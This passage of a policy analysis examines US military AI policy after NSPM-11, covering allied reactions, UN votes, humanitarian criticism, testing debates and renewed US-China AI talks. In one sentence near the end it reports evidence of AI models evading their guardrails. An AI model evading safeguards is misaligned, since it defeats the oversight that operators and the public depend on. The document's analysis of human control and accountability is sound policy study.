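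Michael Horowitz disagrees, finding "more continuity than change on actual AI policy" in NSPM-11. His assessment appears alongside a separate one by Nguyen in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. He argued that experts from both parties had long wanted commanders to remain responsible for how their forces use AI, and that an update to Directive 3000.09 was already expected. Horowitz is a former Biden official, so he has no partisan reason to play down the differences.

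Critics of the 2023 directive unintentionally support Horowitz's reading, because if the rules were as permissive as they claimed, there was less caution to abandon in 2025. Human Rights Watch called the directive "an inadequate response" to the dangers of autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reported a similar conclusion from experts and stressed that the new text did not forbid such weapons.

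Each reading is right about some things, so it helps to take the main elements of policy one at a time.

**Stated aims** changed less than the slogans suggest. Biden's officials also wanted fast adoption and justified it by competition with China, but in 2023 they treated responsibility as a condition of speed. In January 2026 Hegseth ranked speed first and accepted some loss of reliability in return. Trump did not repeat that ranking in NSPM-11, which uses neither "race" nor "dominance".

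The binding rules on autonomous weapons have not changed, as far as the public record shows. The standard of human judgment, the testing requirements and the definition of an autonomous weapon all date from 2023 or earlier. Small Wars Journal expected the revised directive to keep "human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems", but the directive has never contained any, so the view that policy broke with the past rests partly on a safeguard that did not exist. But for other military AI, general duties to test AI and obey the law have replaced specific limits on estimating civilian casualties and on nuclear decisions.

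**Review procedures** were only partly kept. New autonomous weapons still need senior approval twice, but other high-impact AI no longer has a prescribed risk assessment. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, also points to a change in who does the testing. Under Biden, a civilian standards body tested the most advanced models, and companies took part voluntarily. Under NSPM-11, security agencies do the testing and write their requirements into contracts. The new system could be stricter, because a company can decline a voluntary test but not a contractual one. However, the agency judging a model is often the one that wants to use it quickly.

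The clearest break is in **supplier limits**. Under the "any lawful use" clause, a company can no longer sell the Pentagon a model and forbid its use in autonomous weapons, as Anthropic did. In practice, this removes a working restriction on military AI, though a defender of the continuity reading could fairly argue that companies had negotiated such limits for themselves and that government policy had never guaranteed them. Nguyen adds that NSPM-11 settles who controls a system after delivery but not who decides what is lawful. That could be the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress, and he favors Congress.

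**The international position** has also changed considerably. The Political Declaration was an American project, and AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) lists promoting international cooperation among its measures. Steene and Jenks say its supporters committed to keep discussing responsible military use with the rest of the world. None of the four later texts mentions the declaration. The AI Action Plan says too many international efforts have produced burdensome regulations and "vague 'codes of conduct'". The only diplomatic task in NSPM-11 is for the State Department to work with allies on threats from foreign AI, including by sharing intelligence findings.

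Most of the declaration's supporters are not military rivals, so the proposed military talks with China could do more to prevent a flash war than the declaration did if they covered autonomous systems. But the defense strategy does not put AI on the agenda for those talks.

### Did NSPM-11 bring back some of the caution?

Nguyen calls NSPM-11's approach "assured intelligence", meaning that agencies should adopt AI quickly while building the means to check it. He describes the memorandum as "neither deregulation nor acceleration". On this view, Trump required both safeguards and speed, whereas Hegseth had traded safeguards for speed in January.

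The table does not count the terms NSPM-11 relies on, and these give this reading some support. Forms of "reliable", "steerable" and "controllable" occur ten times in NSPM-11 and never in the January memo. Hegseth used "robust" four times in the memo, to describe commercial models in general, competition between teams (twice) and experiments, but never to set a requirement for military AI. NSPM-11 makes it one of four qualities that every system must have.

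The assurance language also requires specific work, such as on standard testing methods. Within five months of Hegseth's memo, an order that outranks it had returned assurance to top-level policy.

Nguyen, however, writes that the standard requires AI to be monitored while it runs and "severable the moment it goes wrong". This is stricter than the text of NSPM-11, whose definition of controllability sets no such time limit. Small Wars Journal also doubted that agencies could speed up adoption and enforce accountability at the same time, because gains in one have usually meant losses in the other.

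NSPM-11 restored concern for whether American systems work and whether the government controls them. But it has no provision to guard against escalation, and a reliable, steerable swarm could still alarm a rival into firing first. The Biden-era texts also dealt with accidents and misuse and largely ignored how two sides' machines might interact, so NSPM-11 resembles them in this respect more than its critics or supporters tend to suggest.

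Horowitz himself questions whether officials will follow the text. He sees a gap between what it says and what people believe the administration will do, and thinks a memorandum about accountability "lands differently" from a White House that has resisted limits on its own power. An early test will be whether Hegseth revises the January memo. Once the follow-up guidance is out, NSPM-11 requires him to update "all relevant policies and guidance" to match its four pillars, and to review them every year. That should include the memo. If he leaves its sentence about "imperfect alignment" unchanged, program managers will have one order to accept the risk and another to ensure their systems are steerable and controllable.

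## How allied governments responded

Until 2025 the United States wrote or helped write many of the shared texts on military AI, and most of its allies signed them. Since then it has voted against several texts that its allies wrote or supported. The larger allies have generally kept their own commitments on human control while adopting AI faster, and some have begun to rely less on American suppliers.

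### The A Coruña summit

Governments have held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States endorsed the outcome documents of the first two, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, but not that of the third, in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026. China did not endorse the third document either. According to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, it was the first REAIM outcome document that neither country supported.

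"Pathways to Action" is a voluntary document that affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourages clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Directive 3000.09 already sets similar requirements for US autonomous weapons, so the content alone does not readily explain the American refusal.

The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 endorsers, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The list also includes Pakistan, a nuclear power that had not joined the US-led Political Declaration as of late 2023. RSIS counted 40 endorsements by late February, compared with more than 60 for the Seoul document and more than 50 for the one from The Hague.

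Of NATO's 32 members, 24 endorsed the declaration. The United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia did not. Several of these countries are close to Russia and may not want to promise restraint, though Finland, Norway and Ukraine also border Russia and did endorse it. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) reported for Reuters that, according to delegates, tension between Washington and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. A government's decision not to endorse could therefore reflect its view of the United States more than its view of AI.

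### Votes at the United Nations

The United States voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI in 2024, but in 2025 it voted against resolutions on both subjects and a new one on AI in nuclear command. The 2025 totals below come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Votes appear in the order for, against, abstaining.

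| Resolution | 2024 vote | December 2025 vote | US vote in 2025 | Allies and partners against or abstaining in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | 164–6–7 | Against | Israel against; Poland and Türkiye abstained |
| Military AI | 165–2–6 (in committee) | 167–5–5 | Against | Israel against |
| AI in nuclear command | No such text | 118–9–44 | Against | Britain, France and Israel against; Japan abstained in committee |

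The reversal on military AI is the most striking, because two US allies, the Netherlands and South Korea, had introduced that resolution. Its main practical step was to arrange informal talks in Geneva. US diplomats warned that this might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (quoted in Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). No other NATO member voted against the resolution or abstained.

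The UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons warns about escalation, while the American documents do not. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes its concern about "miscalculations, lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts". Most NATO governments voted for the resolution. It also calls for work on the elements of a possible agreement, "with a view to future negotiations", which may have mattered more to Washington than the warning. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that the Biden administration had already "vigorously opposed" a mandate for treaty talks.

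The nuclear vote divided the allies differently. The resolution, as printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems. Britain and France voted against it even though they had promised in 2022, in a joint paper with the United States, to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Their votes are weak evidence that either government wants to automate a launch, because the resolution covers whole systems rather than only critical actions, and nuclear powers rarely welcome demands from the Assembly about their arsenals. The American vote is weak evidence for the same reasons, although the United States has since apparently dropped its own written rule in the framework issued with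 NSM-25.

NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) identifies Mexico as a leading sponsor of the resolution. Many of the 44 countries that abstained probably rely on American nuclear protection, as Japan does.

In 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That total does not show how the United States voted. On October 29 that year, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, which suggests that its objections were not confined to AI. Japan had helped sponsor the resolution, which passed 178 to 1. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) notes that the Assembly's committee had adopted the same resolution without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025.

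### Where the United States still takes part

Separate talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In September 2026 all 128 members agreed on a text that a Dutch chair had helped to shape, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November they had to decide what to do with it. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

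The November conference ended after 4 a.m. with a promise to develop new rules within two years. According to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report, Russian opposition weakened the outcome and members left open whether the rules would be binding. The United States could have blocked both the September text and the November compromise under the consensus rule, but it let them pass. Its position on a treaty remains close to Russia's, but it has not left the talks.

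The United States also helps pay for some of the UN's work on military AI. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research set up a center on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026 with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The center is preparing voluntary guidelines for companies and runs a forum on military AI. The US commitment is modest, but it suggests that the government has not rejected all international discussion of the subject.

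The status of the Political Declaration is less clear. The State Department held the endorsers' first plenary in March 2024, and several allies agreed to help lead working groups. The Trump administration does not appear to have publicly convened another plenary, or to have withdrawn from the declaration. Officials could still be meeting privately. But voluntary standards depend on someone organizing the exchange of methods and checking who has adopted what, and there is no public sign that the United States still does this.

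### NATO buys American targeting software

NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in July 2024. Its six principles of responsible use resemble the Pentagon's five from 2020. One NATO principle is that "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". This requires that someone answer for an attack, but not that a person approve each one. In the 2024 revision, NATO called for faster but safe and responsible use of AI, and for shared testing arrangements. The Pentagon paired speed with responsibility in a similar way in 2023.

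In March 2025 NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven software for the command that runs its operations. NATO's military headquarters called the purchase one of the fastest in the alliance's history, taking six months from stating the requirement to acquiring the system, so work must have begun around September 2024, before Trump won the election. Russia's war in Ukraine had already given the allies their own reasons to hurry. In June 2025 NATO leaders endorsed a plan to adopt new technology generally within 24 months. That is quick for NATO, but much longer than the 90 days the Pentagon wants for successful swarms.

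NATO members keep control of their own forces and rules on firing, so the purchase did not transfer any American approval rule to them. But it may make agreement among allied officers weaker evidence that a target is valid. If officers from five countries review a target using the same model and data, and the software has mislabeled a school, all five may repeat the mistake.

### Britain and France

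Britain has followed the United States most closely on speed and suppliers. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, at a cost of more than £1 billion. The web would link sensors, commanders and weapons, so that a drone or jet could destroy a threat detected by a ship's radar. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir and identified possible work worth up to £750 million over five years.

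Under a 2022 policy, Britain opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Officials explained that this involvement could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system beforehand. The standard is therefore about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". The British government also promised that year to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times.

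Britain can endorse the A Coruña document, hurry to automate targeting and buy American software without contradicting itself. It differs from Washington mostly in its diplomacy. British ministers still sign texts about responsible use, and they have not openly accepted "imperfect alignment", as Hegseth has.

France opposes fully autonomous lethal weapons but defines them narrowly. Its defense ethics committee advised in 2021 that the country should renounce them, and the government has taken that position in Geneva. The committee's definition covers only systems that could change their own rules of engagement and act without any assessment by commanders. A "partially" autonomous weapon may identify and attack targets by itself, as long as commanders have assessed the situation and assigned it that task within set limits. Many weapons that the Pentagon classifies as autonomous would count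 as partially autonomous in France, so the French government can approve them without contradicting its position.

France has done more than Britain to avoid depending on American suppliers. It created a defense AI agency in 2024, and the armed forces ministry announced in January 2026 that all its services could use models from Mistral, a French company, on French infrastructure. France's domestic intelligence service still uses Palantir, an American company, and renewed a contract with it in December 2025.

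The rules of the European Union's €150 billion defense loan program, SAFE, reflect the same concern. Generally, no more than 35% of the cost of a product's components may come from outside the EU and a few partner countries. For AI and some other advanced systems, the supplier must also be able to change the design without restrictions imposed by an outside country. NSPM-11 protects US agencies, but not allied governments, from suppliers that might disable or change a model. An ally using an American model has to negotiate its own guarantee, and may also worry that the US government could cut off its access.

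### Other allies

Germany combines all three responses. It has long rejected lethal weapons beyond human control, and it has turned to two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark, for attack drones. However, it still buys major American systems such as the F-35.

Japan's defense ministry issued its first general AI policy in July 2024, with target detection and uncrewed systems among its priorities. In June 2025, it issued guidelines for AI in new equipment. Developers must classify each system by how much its AI influences destructive force, and riskier systems face a legal and policy review. Japan will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that lack meaningful human involvement. Compared with the January 2026 strategy memo, the guidelines add a check early in development, when engineers can still change the design cheaply.

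South Korea hosted the 2024 summit while planning a force that mixes crewed and uncrewed systems, partly because it has fewer young men to conscript. In December 2025, Australia's uncrewed Ghost Bat jet destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile during a test with crewed aircraft. Boeing's Australian subsidiary builds the jet in Australia, an example of how it can be hard to decide whether a product is American.

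| Government | Faster adoption | Commitment on human control | Less reliance on US suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Targeting web by 2027 | Context-appropriate human involvement | Little sign; Palantir partnership |
| France | Defense AI agency since 2024 | No "fully" autonomous lethal weapons, on a narrow definition | Clearest case; Mistral models on French infrastructure |
| Germany | New attack drones | No lethal weapons beyond human control | Partial; German drone makers |
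| Japan | AI policy of 2024 | Meaningful human involvement; early review of riskier systems | Unclear |
| South Korea | Mixed crewed and uncrewed force | Endorsed the 2024 and 2026 summit texts | Partial; large arms industry of its own |
| Australia | Ghost Bat jet | Endorsed the 2026 summit text | Limited; local production by a US-owned company |

### Who approves the shot in a joint operation?

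Suppose a US unit and an allied unit are defending an air base near the Russian border together, and both see the same radar picture. The Americans have put their interceptors in a supervised automatic mode, which Directive 3000.09 permits for base defense without senior review, but the ally's orders require an officer to approve each shot.

If 40 attack drones are detected 20 kilometers from a base, flying at 180 kilometers an hour, they will arrive in 400 seconds. An allied officer who takes ten seconds over each drone has just enough time to approve 40 shots. Cruise missiles flying at 900 kilometers an hour would cover the distance in 80 seconds, leaving time to approve eight. The ally would then have to add more officers, accept some hits or let the Americans take over. If the Americans took over, the ally would keep its approval rule, but the rule would not affect how the base is defended.

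Suppose one of the forty is a small crewed Russian aircraft, off course in bad weather. The allied officer notices it climbing oddly and pauses, but the American system has already fired. Commanders in Moscow see that NATO has shot down a crewed aircraft and have little reason to care which partner's rules applied. In such a case, the fastest system in the coalition sets the risk of escalation for every member, including governments that promised their voters tighter control.

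Coalitions already have ways of handling national differences. Governments attach restrictions, known as caveats, to the forces they contribute. In air campaigns, a senior national officer, informally called a red card holder, can refuse the use of that country's aircraft or bases in a particular strike. These methods suit attacks planned hours ahead, but an officer has no time to refuse in the few seconds before an interceptor launches.

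For air defense, the partners would have to agree on the limits beforehand. They could divide the sky into sectors, or permit automatic fire only at objects too small to carry a person. They could also require the host country's consent before anyone switches to automatic mode. This would add a delay once, before or at the start of an attack, rather than at every shot. But an enemy who learned the limits could exploit them, for example by sending missiles through the sector with the slowest rule.

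In a planned strike, an American headquarters might use Maven to propose a depot as a target and ask an ally to bomb it. The ally's pilot and lawyers need to know how old the imagery is, who checked it and which version of the model identified the depot. A state can be held responsible under international law for knowingly helping another state break that law, so even an ally that supplies only the airfield has reason to ask the same questions.

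Hegseth's timetable makes allies' legal reviews of weapons harder. Most NATO members are parties to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a legal review of every new weapon. The United States is not a party, although the Pentagon conducts similar reviews as a matter of policy. If US forces adopt a new commercial AI model within 30 days of its release, an ally may have reviewed a version that the Americans no longer use. The partners could fix this by sharing test results with each update or by freezing the software for a joint operation, although freezing it would give up some of the speed that Hegseth wants.

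### What allied officials have said

Allied governments have commented more on shared agreements than on American policy. After the September talks in Geneva, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called the consensus text "an important step in the regulation" of autonomous weapons. In November an unnamed diplomat told Reuters that "the military powers managed to impose many obstacles" to a binding protocol. Waldersee reported that governments at A Coruña faced a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each would prefer all militaries to accept limits, but none wants to accept them alone. This helps explain why the same ministers sign texts on responsibility while ordering faster targeting systems.

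No allied government appears to have publicly criticized the January 2026 strategy memo or NSPM-11. Some may agree with the two documents. Others may have objected in private, because they depend on American forces and were already arguing with Washington about trade, Ukraine and defense spending. Governments may also see no need to comment while Directive 3000.09 remains in force. The caveats they attach to their forces in the next joint operation would be better evidence of their views, but governments often keep those secret.

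## How arms control and humanitarian critics read the shift, and the replies

Campaigners, lawyers and retired officers have criticized the American shift far more openly than allied governments have. Only some of their objections would disappear if the software worked well enough.

### Time to check a target

The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to assess the likely harm to civilians. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so a crew under fire may check less than planners at a headquarters.

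The most developed legal objection is in Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that June. It argues that a military that adopts AI to attack faster has created the time pressure itself, so it cannot use that pressure to excuse skipping checks.

If an officer has 90 seconds to decide whether to attack a launcher that is about to fire a missile, a quick check may be all that is feasible. But if the officer has 90 seconds to decide about a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, because headquarters wants a thousand targets by midnight, then by Human Rights Watch's argument the law requires the officer to take longer.

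The pressure can grow as a war goes on. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, worked on Project Maven and was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. At a June 2026 panel, published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, he said that about two weeks into any war, commanders run out of targets prepared in advance and start asking for more. He worried that staff would then "rubber-stamp" whatever the software found.

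The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and helps victims of war, shares this concern. Its chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, told the UN Security Council that the speed of targeting software, combined with people's tendency to trust machines, could replace human judgment instead of supporting it (ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*). The main evidence comes from Gaza, where Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person named by a system called Lavender, often checking only that the target was male.

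The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) acknowledges that American officers work under different rules. It also summarizes the position of US diplomats in Geneva, who say existing law already requires human judgment where it matters. In March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They argue that no single standard could suit both a gun that shoots down drones and a munition that circles over a city.

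That is a good argument against a fixed number of seconds per target. It doesn't answer Human Rights Watch's point about self-imposed haste, which also rests on existing law and could apply to either weapon.

Human Rights Watch had less support for its March claim that Hegseth's January memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment (*US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026)). The memo does not mention the requirement, which remains in Directive 3000.09. Shanahan still called that directive the governing policy in June.

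### Does precision spare civilians?

Trump replied to the humanitarian critics in the opening paragraph of NSPM-11, writing that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". The ICRC partly agrees. It wrote in a 2025 submission to the UN that decision-support software "may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm" if militaries design and use it properly. Shanahan suspected that human error caused the mistaken strike on an Iranian school, and he hoped that future software would detect when a public map shows a school at a target's location.

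Droege told the Security Council that promoters of new weapons have always made such promises, presenting chemical weapons as more benign than artillery in the First World War and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets in the 1980s. These precedents are a reason to distrust sales pitches, but they are weak evidence of how well targeting software performs.

More accurate targeting software may not protect civilians, because it can also let officers attack more targets. If officers misidentify 2% of 200 targets, they make four mistakes. If software halves the error rate but lets them attack 1,000 targets, they make ten. The software therefore protects civilians only if commanders do not use the time it saves to attack many more targets, or if the extra attacks end the war sooner.

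Outsiders cannot do this calculation for the Iran campaign. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, told the panel that the error rate is either classified or unmeasured.

### American withdrawal and restraint elsewhere

Arms control advocates worry that if the United States stops supporting shared limits on military AI, other governments will have less reason to observe them. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group, has closely followed the American votes at the UN, but Feldstein and Shanahan made the argument more directly at the June panel. Feldstein saw "norm erosion across the board" and urged other countries to uphold the rules whatever Washington does. Shanahan said that talk of lethality and speed, with less concern for testing, is "a global message" that persuades other militaries they must keep up. He added that Chinese participants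 in unofficial talks now assume the United States will use AI everywhere, even in its nuclear forces, despite American denials.

Defenders of the shift usually reply that rivals will not wait. US diplomats say that fixed standards would handicap American forces against adversaries who face none. In September 2026 the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. But the critics mostly want a treaty, which would bind every country that joined.

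A better objection is that the most important rivals might not join a treaty. At the November conference in Geneva, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 groups, counts 130 countries in favor of binding rules and about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Because the talks run on consensus, the majority cannot adopt a treaty on its own.

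There is little evidence so far that other governments are following Washington. Support for the UN resolution on autonomous weapons barely fell after the United States changed sides, and the drop in endorsements at the 2026 summit may have had other causes. Votes are also a poor guide to what militaries do. If more militaries automate their weapons, it will be hard to tell whether they are copying the United States or learning from the war in Ukraine, where both sides have been automating theirs.

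### Shanahan's military case for testing

Shanahan wants the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly. In the *Shanahan Defense Paper Series* (2025), published by the Washington think tank SCSP, he urged the Pentagon to speed up plans to combine AI with robotics, including in lethal autonomous weapons. He told the June panel that he liked about 80% of Hegseth's January memo. He objected that in the rest, Hegseth confused responsible AI with diversity programs, favored "going fast at all costs" and demanded "objective truth" from language models, which Shanahan thinks no model can provide.

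He had said in April 2025, before Hegseth's memo, that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or other software that needs constant updates, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Hegseth inherited this weakness, but his 30-day target for deploying new models makes it more serious.

Shanahan's main practical concern is that the newest commercial models go almost straight from the company to combat. Their makers have advised the Pentagon to evaluate them independently, he said, and he was "not convinced that is happening". He would prefer a period of experimentation first. He wrote on LinkedIn, in comments Marcus reprinted in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, that no current language model belongs in a fully autonomous lethal weapon and that it was "ludicrous even to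 suggest it". Anthropic had given the Pentagon much the same technical reason for its own limit.

He does not expect machines to be infallible, because people make mistakes too. He wants the Pentagon to measure how well officers perform alone, the software alone and the two together, and to set the standard from those results.

Such tests would have to resemble war. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that militaries most need autonomy when conditions are new and no person can step in, which is also when trained software is most likely to be confidently wrong. *Testing the Limits* (2026), from Opinio Juris, adds that testers should examine the people and procedures as well as the model. A model that does well on a benchmark may do much worse in a headquarters where officers have seconds to judge each of thousands of results.

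Some serving officers are cautious too. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said that people must be confident AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution* reports that a Pentagon official, asked about this, stressed tools that help troops find and strike targets faster. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told SecurityWeek that the military is more careful than the public often assumes, because commanders want to avoid hitting their own side or the wrong target. Her point applies better to commanders than to the managers whose projects Hegseth has ranked by speed.

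Hegseth told senators in April that "we absolutely have to stay ahead", citing targeting among other uses (Good Morning America, 2026). The Pentagon's best argument is that slow adoption leads to deaths. This argument is strong for a drone jammer but much weaker for software that picks targets, because a fault in that software can also kill the troops it is meant to protect.

Testing may even help the Pentagon adopt AI faster. In the War on the Rocks article *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) agree that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed were "long overdue for removal", but argue that it now needs the staff, policies and facilities to evaluate what it deploys. Without these, they expect AI to stay in a handful of offices that were keen from the start.

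### Who answers for a mistake?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, objects that Trump kept the language of accountability but dropped the instructions for achieving it. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC writes that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to civil liberties. EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although noncitizens have rights too.

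EPIC is right that NSPM-11 contains nothing as detailed as the framework that lapsed with NSM-25. But EPIC wrote four days after Trump signed the memorandum, before the governance policy he had ordered, with "implementation and reporting requirements", was due. The wording about citizens is a smaller problem, because the ban on unlawful surveillance in the same paragraph is not limited to citizens.

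EPIC is mainly concerned with rights at home. In war, the usual American answer is that commanders remain responsible for whatever their weapons do. Stop Killer Robots accepts part of this. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the Geneva talks, it welcomed draft wording that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Establishing what went wrong is harder than deciding who is responsible.

If a commander follows a model's advice and approves a strike that hits a clinic, an investigator would need to know which version of the model was running, what data it used and what the commander saw on the screen. Human Rights Watch warns that secrecy, company confidentiality and the opacity of the models can hide such facts. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* criticizes the lack of even basic information about which systems the Pentagon is adopting and how well they work. If nobody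 can reconstruct an error, formal responsibility for it is unlikely to have much effect. NSPM-11 requires agencies to be able to monitor a system's results, which would help, but its public text does not require them to record the facts an investigator would need.

### Klare's "more cautious" reading

Michael Klare, who writes for the Arms Control Association, reached a more favorable conclusion in September 2026. He saw "a more cautious, custodial stance" in NSPM-11 and in an executive order on AI security that Trump issued on June 2, three days before NSPM-11. Under the order, developers can voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before release, so that they can fix any flaws. Klare attributed the change to evidence of models evading their guardrails, the dispute with Anthropic, and the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find weaknesses in software.

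The text of NSPM-11 partly supports this reading. It requires testing, whereas Hegseth's January memo did not. But the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan had already recommended evaluations and research on control.

Klare's main quotation from the memorandum is misleading. It uses an ellipsis to join "To protect American warfighters" to the order for testing. In the White House text, those words introduce the rule that suppliers must not be able to switch off a system that troops depend on. The order for testing is in the next sentence, and its stated aims are confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. Of these, reliability has the most to do with whether a weapon hits the right target.

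Two of the other restraints Klare lists do little to limit the military. The power to end contracts applies to suppliers, and the surveillance ban covers only surveillance that is unauthorized or already unlawful.

Small Wars Journal saw the opposite, a shift toward speed, but its reading is compatible with Klare's because it compared the memorandum with Biden's directives, while Klare compared it with Trump's earlier ones. Other evidence supports Klare's view. Rocco reports in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* that Vice President JD Vance spoke publicly about the need for safeguards on autonomous weapons the week before NSPM-11. Rocco's organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the memorandum's plans for testing. Trump had become more cautious about flawed models and uncooperative suppliers, but the memorandum's public text shows no such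 change on escalation.

### A ban, binding rules or better testing

The critics want different remedies. The strictest comes from rights groups, whose joint statement in June 2026 opposed any use of AI to recommend, prioritize or support the targeting of people, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions until governments agree on safeguards. The ICRC would allow AI targeting software under human judgment, but wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

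| Critic | Software that recommends targets | Weapons that choose their own targets |
|---|---|---|
| Rights groups' joint statement | No use for targeting people | Outside its main focus |
| Human Rights Watch | Moratorium until safeguards exist | Treaty with bans and limits |
| ICRC | Acceptable if well designed and people judge whether attacks are lawful | Treaty that bans unpredictable weapons and strictly regulates others |
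| Shanahan | Acceptable after independent testing | Acceptable in principle, but not with current language models |

These positions would still differ with better technology. If fair trials showed that an autonomous weapon misidentified people half as often as soldiers do, Shanahan would probably accept it, while the ICRC would also ask whether its users could predict its effects. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a personal essay on the ICRC's blog, raises an objection that no test result could answer. It treats the subject as "a moral line" and argues that talk of "acceptable risk" obscures that line.

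The remedies also differ in how easy they are to enforce. A moratorium on targeting software would be very hard to verify, because no one can tell from a bomb crater whether a program or an analyst suggested the target. Better testing is easier to arrange because the Pentagon could start without a treaty or a new law, but it would not limit other countries.

The Lieber Institute article suggests a compromise that would accept the flexible American standard but require minimum procedures for human review, systems that officers can understand, and tighter control over the riskiest functions. Hegseth could include all three in the revised Directive 3000.09 without accepting the term "human control".

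## Official US-China talks on military AI risk

A revised directive or tougher testing would restrain only American weapons, but a flash war would involve weapons on both sides. In 2026 the United States and China resumed official talks on AI after a gap of more than two years and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. So far finance and trade officials have led the talks, and there is no public sign that either military has taken part.

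### What Trump inherited

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

That November, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear statement covers only the decision, not the warnings that might prompt it, and required little of either leader. But it was the first time the two countries' leaders had taken the same position on AI and nuclear weapons, and later negotiators could build on it.

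Nobody did so in 2025. The talks stopped, though neither government appears to have withdrawn the statement. A Reuters report of September 2026, relayed by 华侨网's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), described the meeting planned for that month as the first formal bilateral talks on AI of Trump's second term. The nuclear rule in NSM-25's framework had apparently also lapsed by then.

### From Beijing to New York

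Trump and Xi agreed to new talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there that the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he said the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead".

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reported that the two governments had announced few details about the talks by July. Chow also wrote that concern had grown in both capitals since April, when Anthropic released its Mythos model, which was unusually good at cyberattacks. Fear of hacking may therefore have done more than fear of autonomous weapons to restart the talks.

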